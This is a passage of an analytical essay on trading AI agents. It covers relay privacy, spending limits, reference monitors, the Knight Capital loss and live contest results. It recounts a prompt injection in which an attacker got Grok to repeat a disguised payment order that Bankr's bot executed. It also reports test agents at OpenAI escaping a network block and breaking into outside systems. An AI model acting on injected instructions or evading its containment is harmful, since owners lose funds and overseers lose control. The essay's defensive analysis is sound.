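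A relay that sends a trade to only one builder can be much slower, because the trade must wait until that builder wins a block. Titan, the largest builder in the recent data from *No Place to Hide*, produced 48% of blocks. If each block is an independent contest, a trade that only Titan holds waits about two blocks on average and has a 14% chance of missing three in a row. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) identifies 12 delayed trades that only one builder had at first and that later appeared in the public mempool, where an attacker apparently sandwiched one of them. These trades may have become public because some relays stop keeping a trade private after a few failed attempts. An agent that needs privacy should choose a relay that lets the trade expire instead.

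**Failed trades.** A success rate of 85% would be a serious cost in an agent's normal trading. For the invented account from the first section, 15 of 100 trades would fail. At the average size of $2,000, those 15 would have earned $15 after ordinary trading costs, and more if the failures were concentrated among purchases made while the price was rising. But Vinyas and Janicot suggest that some failures came from fees that were too low during busy periods, and an agent can retry with a higher fee. In an undated product listing, Flashbots says that more than 97% of its transactions go through within three blocks.

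At $3,000 per ether, MEV Blocker's average refund was worth $10.50 per swap. But only about a quarter of swaps led to a back-run, and no swap between ether and USDC did, because one trade barely moved the price of such a liquid pair. Flashbots reports more than 400 ether refunded and 27 million transactions protected, which is about 4 cents per transaction at the same ether price. An agent that trades popular tokens in small amounts shouldn't count on refunds as income.

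**Tips.** On Solana, users can add a tip to get a transaction through Jito's bundle route. *No Place to Hide* doesn't measure how much users pay, but a fixed tip is a larger share of a small trade. A 10-cent tip would cost 0.5 basis points on a $2,000 trade and 20 basis points on a $50 trade.

### What the agent buys, and from whom

Suppose the invented account makes 100 trades of $2,000 a month on Ethereum, with a slippage tolerance of 1%, so each attack costs it at most about $20. At the average attack rate for public transactions in late 2024, it would lose up to $67 a month to sandwich attacks, or 3.4 basis points of its trading volume. At the rate for private transactions, it would lose less than $1. A relay would be worthwhile at these rates even if its delay cost a full basis point, or $20 a month. But if the agent trades only in deep pools, attackers have little reason to target it,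 and the saving could be close to zero.

To get that saving, the agent has to trust several firms it can't supervise. A plain private relay requires trust in its operator and in every builder that receives the trade. An auction also requires trust in the searchers and in the rules that limit what they see. On a rollup, the agent relies mainly on the operator that orders transactions. On Solana, it relies mainly on the next few validators and the application that submits the trade. Sending the same trade through several services may speed it up, but it also increases the number of firms that could leak it.

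Completed trades are public, so the owner can check afterward whether the relay deserved his trust. He can look for an address that bought just before his agent and sold soon after, including in neighboring blocks. At a risk of 0.04% per trade, an account making 100 trades a month would be attacked about once every two years on average. If the relay leaked so badly that the risk rose to the public rate of 3.4%, the average would be about three attacks a month, and the chance of a month with none would be only about 3%.

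## Spending limits and the Bankr wallet thefts

Someone who controls an agent's wallet can take everything in a single transfer, whereas a sandwich attack takes only part of one trade. In May 2026, attackers twice stole money from wallets set up by Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions written in ordinary language. A spending limit of a few hundred dollars a day would have prevented nearly all of the first loss, but might not have prevented any of the second.

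### The transfer from Grok's wallet

Bankr creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with its bot. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's language model, which replies to users in public. On May 4, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), Bankr's bot reported sending 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an unauthorized address. The attacker had disguised a payment instruction and got Grok to repeat it in plain language in a public reply, which the bot treated as an order from the wallet's owner.

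The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts them near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back. By BeInCrypto's figure, that would leave about $35,000 missing.

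What happens to the rest is disputed. 0xDeployer said he would discuss it with the DRB community, and CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, calls it theft and says the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

Bankr also said that it holds no keys and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. But according to the documentation for Base, the network on which the transfer took place, Bankr stores and manages the keys of its agent wallets. The two statements may describe different products. Who holds the keys matters because a company that holds them can refuse to sign a suspicious transfer.

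Bankless reports an earlier, similar incident in March 2025, when a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether in trading fees. Bankr then stopped its bot from responding to Grok, but it left out that block when it later rewrote the bot and added a stricter one only after the theft in May. A general spending cap would have protected the wallet even without the block.

### The breach of 14 wallets

On May 19, Bankr posted that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It suspended all transactions and promised to reimburse every loss. The Merkle (2026) puts the total loss at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist (2026) says nobody has confirmed an exact figure and some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from one wallet. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, some of which may have come from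 elsewhere.

The cause is less certain than many reports suggest. Yu Xian attributed the breach to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, but the explanation he quoted came from the bot's reply on X. An automated reply is weak evidence of what caused a break-in, especially from a bot involved in a widely reported theft two weeks earlier. The Merkle describes the method of the first theft as if it were that of the second.

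Other evidence points to stolen keys. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether in the breach, said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This advice fits a key theft, although a company that didn't yet know the cause might give the same advice as a precaution.

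### Which limit would have reduced each loss

Two other losses help show what each control protects against, because neither involved deceiving a model with planted text. In March 2025, an attacker got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and queued instructions that sent the attacker 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. On February 22, 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holdings, about $250,000 by its own account, instead of the intended small tip. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, told it to "make no mistakes" and given it $50,000.

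The table applies two simple controls to all four cases. Each wallet can send at most $500 per transaction and per day, and only to addresses on a set list.

| Loss | With a $500 cap | With a list of allowed recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet, about $174,000 | At most $500 a day | Nothing, unless the attacker was on the list |
| 14 Bankr wallets, $170,000 or more | At most $7,000 a day if the attacker had to go through Bankr; no protection if he had the keys | Nothing if he had to go through Bankr; no protection if he had the keys |
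| AIXBT, about $106,000 | At most $500 a day if the control panel couldn't raise the cap | Nothing if the control panel couldn't change the list |
| Lobstar Wilde, about $250,000 | The wallet rejects the mistaken transfer and allows a small tip | The wallet rejects both the mistaken transfer and the tip |

A thief with a wallet's private key can sign a transaction and send it directly to the blockchain, bypassing any limit that exists only in Bankr's software. If the May 19 thefts happened this way, the victims needed better protection for their keys or a wallet whose limits were enforced by the blockchain.

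In August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24-hour period. A working limit of that size would have rejected the DRB transfer on May 4, so Bankr either introduced the limit later or didn't apply it to Grok's wallet.

BeInCrypto reports that before the Grok theft, the attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that switched on its full transfer powers, but CryptoSlate reports that he found the token already in the wallet. Either way, a stranger shouldn't be able to loosen a wallet's limits by sending it something.

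### Caps, lists, restricted keys and delays

A daily cap can cover a calendar day or a rolling 24 hours. Under a calendar-day cap of $2,000, a thief can take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. Under a rolling cap, he has to wait a full day to take the second $2,000. Both kinds need a price for every token the agent holds, and a thinly traded token is hard to price. Estimates of the DRB tokens' value differ by a third, and someone who could briefly push down the recorded price could move more of them under the same dollar cap.

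A list of allowed recipients can stop theft completely if it contains only the owner's accounts and covers every way money can leave. On many blockchain exchanges, a trader can have purchased tokens delivered to another address, so a list that applies only to plain transfers would still allow theft through a trade.

Spending limits can also fail to stop losses from permissions the wallet granted earlier. To sell a token on a blockchain exchange, a wallet usually first approves the exchange's contract to take up to a stated amount. This approval lasts until the contract has taken that amount or the wallet revokes it. Circle, the company behind the USDC stablecoin, therefore counts the full approved amount toward an agent wallet's limits as soon as the agent requests the approval. It also warns that these limits don't revoke earlier approvals. If an agent approved 10,000 USDC for a contract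 that turns out to be malicious, the contract can still take the money, even if the owner has since set a lower limit.

Agents on an exchange or at a broker can use a key that allows trading but not withdrawals. Anchorage Digital, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, recommends separate keys for internal and external transfers. It requires several people to approve withdrawals and tells customers never to make an agent one of the approvers. Separating trading from withdrawals barely limits most trading agents, because they need to buy and sell all day but rarely need to send money anywhere.

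Delays give the owner time to react. If Bankr's optional recipient list is on, a new address can't receive money until a cooling-off period ends. The delay must be longer than the owner takes to notice a change, so a one-day delay gives little protection to someone who checks the account every three days.

### Why the model should not enforce the limit

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model inside an agent the way an operating system treats an unknown program, as something that may misbehave for any reason. The model can request an action, but a separate component called a reference monitor allows it only if it follows fixed rules. For a wallet, the rules might be a list of recipients and a daily cap. The same rules apply whether the request came from a prompt injection, a thief using the control panel or an arithmetic error by the model.

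A second language model is a poor substitute, because an attacker can try to deceive it too. The risk manager that Na and colleagues defeated so easily was a language model, though they caution that this doesn't show risk managers are weak in general. They attacked it directly, and it both enforced the safety rules and made the final decision, so nothing checked its answer.

The monitor has to check every request, which security engineers call complete mediation. A wallet that checks transfers but ignores approvals doesn't meet this requirement. The rules should also allow the agent no more than its task requires, which engineers call least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places but exempted a network-testing command that could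 do the same.

Very capable agents might also find a way around the monitor. During tests at OpenAI in which some of the models' safeguards were off, agents blocked from the internet reached it through a shared service for downloading software, then broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply the principles everywhere, since the shared service could make requests that nobody had authorized. That description is fair, but a wallet owner can't inspect every service that his wallet provider trusts.

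Spending rules are easier to write than most security rules. A computer can't easily check an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data," because someone has to decide what counts as sensitive. A limit of $2,000 a day to three named addresses leaves little to interpret. Lowering the limit is also safe if the monitor works, because a $1,000 cap never allows a payment that the $2,000 cap would have blocked, whereas retraining a model to resist one trick may make it vulnerable to another.

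### What wallets and brokers offered in 2026

Smart-contract wallets can enforce spending limits through a program on the blockchain. The owner gives the agent a restricted key, and if a transaction signed with that key would break the limits, the program rejects it. A thief who steals the agent's key is bound by the same limits unless he also obtains the owner's key or finds a bug in the program.

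Many agent wallets instead check limits on the provider's servers before signing. MetaMask, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, keeps the keys of its server wallet in protected hardware that the agent can't read, according to MetaMask's *Architecture*. Owners can also use their own keys, but only the server wallet offers a choice of guardrails, according to MetaMask's *Trading modes*.

| Service | Limits | Who can change them | Main gap |
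|---|---|---|---|
| Bankr | $500 per transaction and per 24 hours by default | The owner, on Bankr's website | The recipient list is off by default |
| MetaMask Guard Mode | A 24-hour cap and lists of allowed networks and addresses | The owner, who approves a higher cap by phone or email | Switching to Beast Mode removes the cap and the lists |
| Circle agent wallet | 100 USDC a month by default | The owner, with a code sent by email | The caps cover only USDC and the euro token EURC |
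| Binance Agentic Wallet | A daily cap and a choice of tradable tokens | The owner, in Binance's app | A high cap protects a small account poorly |
| Robinhood agent account | The money the owner puts into a separate account | The owner | The customer bears all losses from the agent's trades |

Binance lets the agent read its settings but not change them, which is the right arrangement. The emailed codes and links from Circle and MetaMask are safe only if the agent can't read the owner's email. Many people give an AI assistant access to their inbox, and an attacker who took over the assistant could then raise its spending limit. Switching MetaMask to Beast Mode triggers a confirmation prompt, and the owner should check that the agent can't answer it.

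Circle's spending caps would not have limited the May 4 transfer of DRB tokens, because they count only USDC and EURC. Circle's lists of allowed contracts might have blocked the transfer, but the owner has to set up a list on each blockchain the agent uses.

At a broker, the main protection is usually a separate account. Robinhood also notifies the customer of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. Public, another broker, keeps everything the agent does inside one brokerage account. That makes it harder to steal assets by transferring them out, but it doesn't protect the owner from bad trades.

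Customers probably won't be compensated for an agent's bad investment decisions. Finder compared several platforms' terms and found that all of them leave this risk with the customer. The American fund that protects brokerage customers covers up to $500,000 when a broker fails and assets are missing, but not losses from an agent buying the wrong stock. Bankr's promise to reimburse its 14 victims was more generous than anything in these terms, but Bankr made it only after the thefts. MetaMask offers a subscription that covers up to $10,000 a month for eligible transactions it had classed as safe.

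### How much a daily cap can save

With a rolling daily cap, the most a thief can take is:

largest theft = the smaller of the account balance and (daily cap × days until someone stops him)

If a $20,000 account has a $2,000 cap per rolling 24 hours and a theft is detected after three days, the thief can take at most $6,000. But if the cap also applies to purchases, the agent needs four days to build an $8,000 position. If the cap instead resets each calendar day, the thief can take up to $8,000, because 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days.

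| Daily cap | Largest theft, detection after three days | Largest theft, detection within one day | Days to build an $8,000 position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,500 | $500 | 16 |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 4 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | 2 |
| $8,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | 1 |

Detecting a theft within one day instead of three cuts the largest possible loss from $6,000 to $2,000 without delaying trades, and a free alert on the owner's phone may be enough to do it. Lowering the cap to about $667 a day would achieve the same reduction, but the $8,000 position would then take 12 days.

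The value of the $2,000 cap depends on how likely theft is. At the first section's assumed chance of one in a thousand each month, the cap reduces the expected loss from $20 to $6, saving $14 a month. But the cap can also reduce trading profit. An agent might have an edge of 10 basis points that halves every day. An $8,000 position would then earn $16 over the purchase and the sale if bought at once, but only about $7.50 if bought in four daily parts. With two such positions a month, the cap would cost the owner $17 in lost profit, more than it saves. If the chance of theft were one in a hundred, the cap would save $140 a month, far more than the lost profit.

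Owners should also find out which transactions count toward a limit. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* counts swaps, although the money stays in the wallet. Someone who exchanges $10 of USDC for ether and then the ether for another token has used $20 of the limit. Transactions above the limit need the owner's approval. Without approvals, a $2,000 daily cap of this kind would allow the invented account to trade only $60,000 in 30 days instead of $200,000. With the paid package of defenses, which leaves 2 basis points, the account would earn $12 a month before its $30 running cost, for a net loss of $18.

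A cap that counts sales can also keep the agent from getting out of a losing position. If bad news arrives about an $8,000 position, the agent may be able to sell only $2,000 that day while the price keeps falling. A tight cap on money leaving the account and a looser one on trades inside it would make more sense. Sales that turn a risky token into dollars could be exempt, as long as the dollars stay in the account and the agent sells near the market price.

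### Losses that stay within the limits

The bound above limits losses from transfers, but not losses from trades that every rule permits. If an opponent can get the agent to buy $2,000 worth of something each day at a price 1% too high, the agent loses $20 a day, or $600 over 30 days, without ever exceeding its cap. Timber Hill's robot in Oslo lost its money in much this way, through hundreds of ordinary trades.

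A thief can do the same on purpose. If he controls an agent whose key allows trading but not withdrawals, he can have it buy a nearly worthless token from him at an inflated price. A list of permitted assets makes this harder, because he can't easily move the price of a widely traded stock. So does a rule that rejects any order priced too far from an independent market price, like the limit that would have saved the Aave user $50 million.

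Small losses are also hard to notice by looking at a few trades. When Na and colleagues attacked their risk manager, a typical successful attack did not change the final balance of the $100,000 account, and the average loss was $43 per attempt.

A loss limit can catch accumulated losses. The owner might set the broker's software to stop the agent if the account falls by 5% in a month, or $1,000 on $20,000. But ordinary price movements can also trigger the limit. If the account held a single typical American stock, with a daily volatility of 1.9%, it would fall that far at some point in about half of all months. Comparing the account with a market index removes some of these false alarms. The owner can also compare the price of each trade with the market price a few minutes later, which may reveal a pattern of bad purchases long before it shows in the balance.

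### Approval needs an approver

Human approval can stop a theft that fits within every cap, but only if someone is awake and paying attention. It also delays legitimate trades. Suppose the agent finds a trade at midnight with an edge of 10 basis points, and the edge halves every three hours. If the owner approves the trade eight hours later, the edge has shrunk to 1.6 basis points, less than the trading costs. Requiring approval for every order would in effect stop an agent that trades around the clock from trading at night.

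Approving trades also takes the owner's time. If the owner of the invented account had to approve all 100 of its monthly trades, at one minute each, he would work 100 minutes to earn $10, or $6 an hour. He would probably stop reading the requests well before the end of the month.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists several ways people weaken a secure system: users approve requests they don't understand, administrators set permissions too loosely, and programmers leave bugs in the component that does the checking. Approval therefore works best for rare events. A new recipient, a higher cap or a payment above $1,000 might come up twice a month, and the owner has time to check those properly. He also needs to see the amount and destination as the wallet calculates them, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the attacker's claims.

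If the owner doesn't answer, the wallet should treat that as a refusal. This protects his money but may make him miss a good trade or leave him unable to sell in a falling market. An owner who can't accept that needs a second person who can approve transactions, which is practical for a firm but less so for someone with $20,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The most expensive case of an unenforced limit was at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. The firm installed new order-routing software in the summer of 2012. According to a 2013 order against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, a technician left one of eight servers without the new code. On August 1, customers' orders on that server activated an old, unused function that kept buying and selling without registering that the orders were complete.

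In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost more than $460 million, and a rival soon took it over.

A cap on each order would have done little, because most of the orders were of ordinary size. Knight needed a cap on their total. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but no software stopped the orders when the account passed it. Knight's loss was about 7% of its unwanted positions. At the same rate, a working $2 million limit would have held the loss to about $140,000.

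Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Losses may grow faster than a person can diagnose the fault, so the automatic limit has to take effect first.

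### The market access rule

American law already required such limits under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. Before orders reach an exchange, a broker's systems must reject any that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

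*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same principle to language models. The program that requests trades doesn't determine whether it has exceeded its limit. Knight's case also shows that a written limit achieves little if it isn't connected to the software that sends orders.

When the SEC adopted the rule, it estimated that an average broker would spend about $20,500 a year on hardware and software to maintain the controls, in addition to staff time. For the invented account, which trades $200,000 a month, that would be about 85 basis points of turnover, more than eight times its gross edge. A broker that spread this over 10,000 customers would pay about $2 a year for each. Small owners therefore depend on limits that a broker or wallet provider builds once for all its customers.

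The rule only partly protects a trading agent's owner. Its credit limits keep a customer from running up debts that the broker can't cover, and its error checks should catch an absurd price. But a $20,000 account can still lose most of its money on normal-looking orders that it can afford. The rule also applies only to orders sent to securities markets through a broker, so it didn't protect the owners of Bankr's wallets, who had to rely on whatever limits Bankr provided.

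## Whether live trading agents have enough edge to pay for defenses

A broker's spending limit costs a small owner almost nothing, but the owner has to pay for most other defenses out of trading profits. The hypothetical account in the first section could afford them because its assumed gross edge was 10 basis points. Few public records of real agents support such an assumption.

### Alpha Arena's first season

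The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, a contest that the research firm Nof1 began on October 18, 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, without human help, on the blockchain exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts follow a coin's price, never expire, and let a trader take a position several times larger than the account. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, volumes and technical indicators, but no news, and decided whether to trade.

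ForkLog (2025) gives the balances at the end of the season on November 3.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Other reports put GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at more than 62% in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* and 63% in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

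Borrowing made the results extremely volatile. In one trade that Nof1 published, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin with an account worth $10,259. Bitcoin rose less than 3%, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. Claude still finished the season down 42%.

Fees also took a large share. By October 31, Qwen had paid $1,565 and DeepSeek $568, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025). If we assume Qwen paid 4.5 basis points per dollar traded, it had traded $3.5 million by then on a $10,000 account. Its final profit of $2,231 would be at most 6 basis points of its total turnover. Fees mattered even more in early trial runs, because the models kept taking small gains that didn't cover the cost of trading. Nof1 rewrote the prompt, asking the models for fewer, larger trades with a planned exit.

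The contest's website also showed each model's positions and exit prices while it was trading. An opponent could have tried to push the market to one of those prices, but moving bitcoin's price would hardly have been worth the expense to exploit a $10,000 account. We can't tell from the final balances how much a model lost this way and how much it lost through bad trades, because a live account's balance shows only what is left after fees and any losses to opponents.

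### Later seasons and larger fleets

Nof1 moved the next season to American stocks and ran four competitions over two weeks. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 gained 12% on average and made money in all four. GPT-5.1 came second, although GPT-5 had come last in the first season. Aigazine, a weaker source, reports that shortly after the season Grok had $11,139, GPT-5.1 had $8,912, and the first season's two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, had less than $6,000 each. The models and markets had changed, but luck would also produce a reversal this complete.

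Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two much larger groups of agents that their company operated. In February and March 2026, users put real ether into 3,505 accounts, and a Qwen model traded 12 joke tokens with it for 21 days. The typical account kept 49% of its value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest token, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary markets. They still show how predictable such agents can be as a group. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour, and anyone who had bought it earlier could have sold to them.

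The other group consisted of several hundred user-designed agents that traded perpetual futures from June 2026, mostly in simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices. By July 26, the agents had lost $217,000 after fees of 5.5 basis points, or $148,000 before fees. The $69,000 difference implies about $125 million of trading, so the gross edge was about −12 basis points per dollar traded. Opponents can't have caused much of that loss, because nobody can trade against a simulated order. The true edge might well be even lower, since the simulator charged nothing for slippage or the periodic payments between holders of these contracts.

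Much of the damage came from poor risk control. The agents typically used five times leverage in both calm and volatile markets. The simulator forcibly closed 205 of 6,400 positions because losses had used up nearly all the money behind them, and these positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. The real exchange forces closures earlier than the simulator did, so it would probably have closed more positions this way.

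Other live tests are no more encouraging. *LiveOption* (2026) had agents trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Typical returns were negative in every task. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) had models trade American stocks hourly with simulated money, starting in November 2025, and found that models good at explaining finance often struggled to trade.

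### Profits that disappear after the training cutoff

Many published agents do far better than this in backtests, which replay old prices and news. But a language model is trained on text up to a cutoff date, so in a backtest of earlier years, its training data may already show which companies did well. *Profit Mirage* (2025) named this problem. According to Sury's summary of the result in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the best agents lose at least half their performance when tested on periods after the cutoff, and many have no measurable profit left.

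*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested this memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over particular 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time. The correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its cutoff. But showing the model the real company names didn't improve its forecasts, so remembering the past doesn't always lead to better trades.

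A backtest can also leak future information if it handles dates carelessly. The same study tested a simple rule of buying after good earnings news and selling short after bad news. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade when the study matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when it used the actual publication times and traded at the next market opening. Many headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the first version was trading at prices from before the news.

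Ye, Han and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Alpha Illusion*. They argue, in a passage quoted in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, that public evidence can't yet separate real forecasting ability from the effects of leaked information, ignored trading costs and short samples. Even a test without these flaws would leave other problems, such as the gap between a model's stated confidence and the odds a trader could bet on. In Alpha Arena, for example, Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to results.

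The most careful test on data from after models' training cutoffs is the 2026 part of *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Six models traded 56 large American stocks from January 2 to November 11. Their average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. The paper tests for stock-picking skill using each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investing styles would have earned. In runs with company names hidden, alpha averaged −1.6%, −1.2% and −8.7% a year for the three models whose training ended before 2026.

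The study also covered 2020 and 2022. None of its 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Two models earned about as much with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as with the correct ones. If an agent's news doesn't affect its profit, paying to verify that news can only protect it from fakes.

### How long it takes to establish an edge

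Failing to find an edge in a short contest doesn't prove that there is none. The usual test divides the average daily return by its uncertainty, which shrinks with the square root of the number of days:

t = (average daily return ÷ daily volatility) × √(number of days)

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence that a result isn't just luck. An agent with a true daily edge of 0.1% and a daily volatility of 3% needs 3,600 trading days for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. That is about 14 years for stocks, or nearly 10 for cryptocurrencies, which trade every day. The measured value would still fall below 2 by chance about half the time. The agent would need about 7,300 days for an 80% chance of reaching 2.

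Over the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first season, the same agent would have an expected t-statistic of 0.14. It would need an edge of almost 1.5% a day to have an expected t-statistic of 2 over that period.

*Zero alpha* (2025) tested the contest's interim results by simulating random trades with coins, borrowing and trading frequency similar to the models'. Around October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. A random trader did as well as the best model in about 10% of simulations, so among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is 47%. The models' bets overlapped, so the real chance was probably lower, but it would still not be surprising for the leader to do that well by luck. By the end of the contest, the models' results looked no better than random trading.

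Repeating a test shows how much of the result is noise. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Barton and colleagues found that shifting an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), models may make very different trades from one run to the next, even with settings meant to make their choices repeatable.

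These tests would also miss an edge as small as the invented account's. With its paid defenses, that account earns $10 a month on $20,000, or 0.6% a year. The alpha of a typical one-year run in the stock study had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, confirming a 0.6% annual profit would take 576 years.

An owner can learn more quickly by looking at individual trades and subtracting the market's return from each trade's return. In the same study, the return on a news trade held until the next day's close typically varied by about 2.6% either way. At that level of variation, an average gain of 0.2% per position would reach a t-statistic of 2 after about 700 positions. At 100 positions a month, that takes about seven months, or more than two years if trading costs reduce the average gain to 0.1%. Positions opened on the same day aren't fully independent, and Barton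 and colleagues found that treating them as independent understated the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.5.

### What an agent costs to run

The cost of model calls can be negligible or ruinous, depending on the model and how often the agent calls it. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave several models the same 416 trading situations. Qwen3.7-plus cost $8.25, or about 2 cents per decision, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, or about 49 cents per decision. Their decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality.

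| Decisions | Qwen3.7-plus, per month | Claude Fable 5, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | $0.60 | $15 |
| Once an hour | $14 | $352 |
| Every three minutes | $286 | $7,048 |
| Every two minutes | $428 | $10,572 |

At these prices, a $10,000 account that consulted Claude Fable 5 every two minutes would spend more than its entire capital in a month.

Hosting is usually a small expense, because the model runs on its provider's computers and the agent needs only a simple server. Company filings are free, but a professional news feed with exact publication times may cost more than everything else combined. The calculations below assume monthly costs of $10 for a server and $100 for a fast news feed.

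### A monthly ledger for two strategies

Both strategies start with $20,000 and trade large American stocks. The fast one trades within minutes of a headline and holds until the next day's close. The slow one buys when the market opens after a good earnings report and holds for five trading days.

The estimate of the fast strategy's edge comes from the last 58 trading days of the 2026 data in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Trading in the direction of the news beat the market by 0.28% per position on earnings and forecasts and 0.07% on other news, after costs of 5 basis points each way. Adding the costs back and weighting by the number of events gives about 0.20% per position, or 10 basis points per dollar traded, since each position involves a purchase and a sale. For the slow strategy, stocks with good earnings news beat the market by 0.34% over five days, or 17 basis points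 per dollar traded.

Both numbers are favorable estimates. The fast strategy's gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slow strategy's gain reached a t-statistic of 2, but only two of the 22 kinds of news did, about as many as chance would produce.

| Monthly input | Fast | Slow | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 100 of $2,000 | 10 of $4,000 | Fast: frequency of news in the study; slow and all sizes: assumed |
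| Gross edge | 10 basis points | 17 basis points | Study's estimates, both uncertain |
| Ordinary trading cost | 5 basis points | 5 basis points | Assumed |
| Fake reports traded on | 2 | 1 every ten months | Assumed |
| Loss on each fake | 3% of the position | 3% of the position | Assumed |
| Chance of losing the whole account | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Model calls | 2,100 at 2 cents | 21 at 2 cents | Number assumed; price from the 416 decisions |
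| News feed | $100 | $0 | Assumed |
| Server | $10 | $10 | Assumed |

The cheapest defense is an account that lets the agent trade but not withdraw money. In the ledger, this is assumed to remove the risk of theft at no cost. An agent using the fast strategy can also buy a second news feed for $100 and wait 20 minutes for confirmation. In the example, this stops 90% of fake reports, but the strategy's edge halves every hour, so waiting reduces it. An agent using the slow strategy can also stop 90% of fakes, with no extra fee or delay, by checking each report against the company's own filing before the market opens.

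| Dollars per month | Fast, undefended | Fast, no withdrawals | Fast, no withdrawals and confirmation | Slow, undefended | Slow, no withdrawals and filing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Gross edge | 400 | 400 | 317 | 136 | 136 |
| Ordinary trading cost | −200 | −200 | −200 | −40 | −40 |
| Cost of defenses | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake news | −120 | −120 | −12 | −12 | −1 |
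| Theft | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Running cost | −152 | −152 | −152 | −10 | −10 |
| Profit | −92 | −72 | −147 | +54 | +85 |

These profits are relative to holding an index fund, so a loss means the owner would do better with the fund.

The slow strategy succeeds here because it needs few model calls and no paid feed, but its edge is much harder to confirm. At the 1.9% daily volatility from earlier sections, a five-day return typically varies by about 4.2%, so the owner would need about 600 positions, or five years of trading, to confirm the edge. If the true edge is zero, the defended slow account loses $51 a month.

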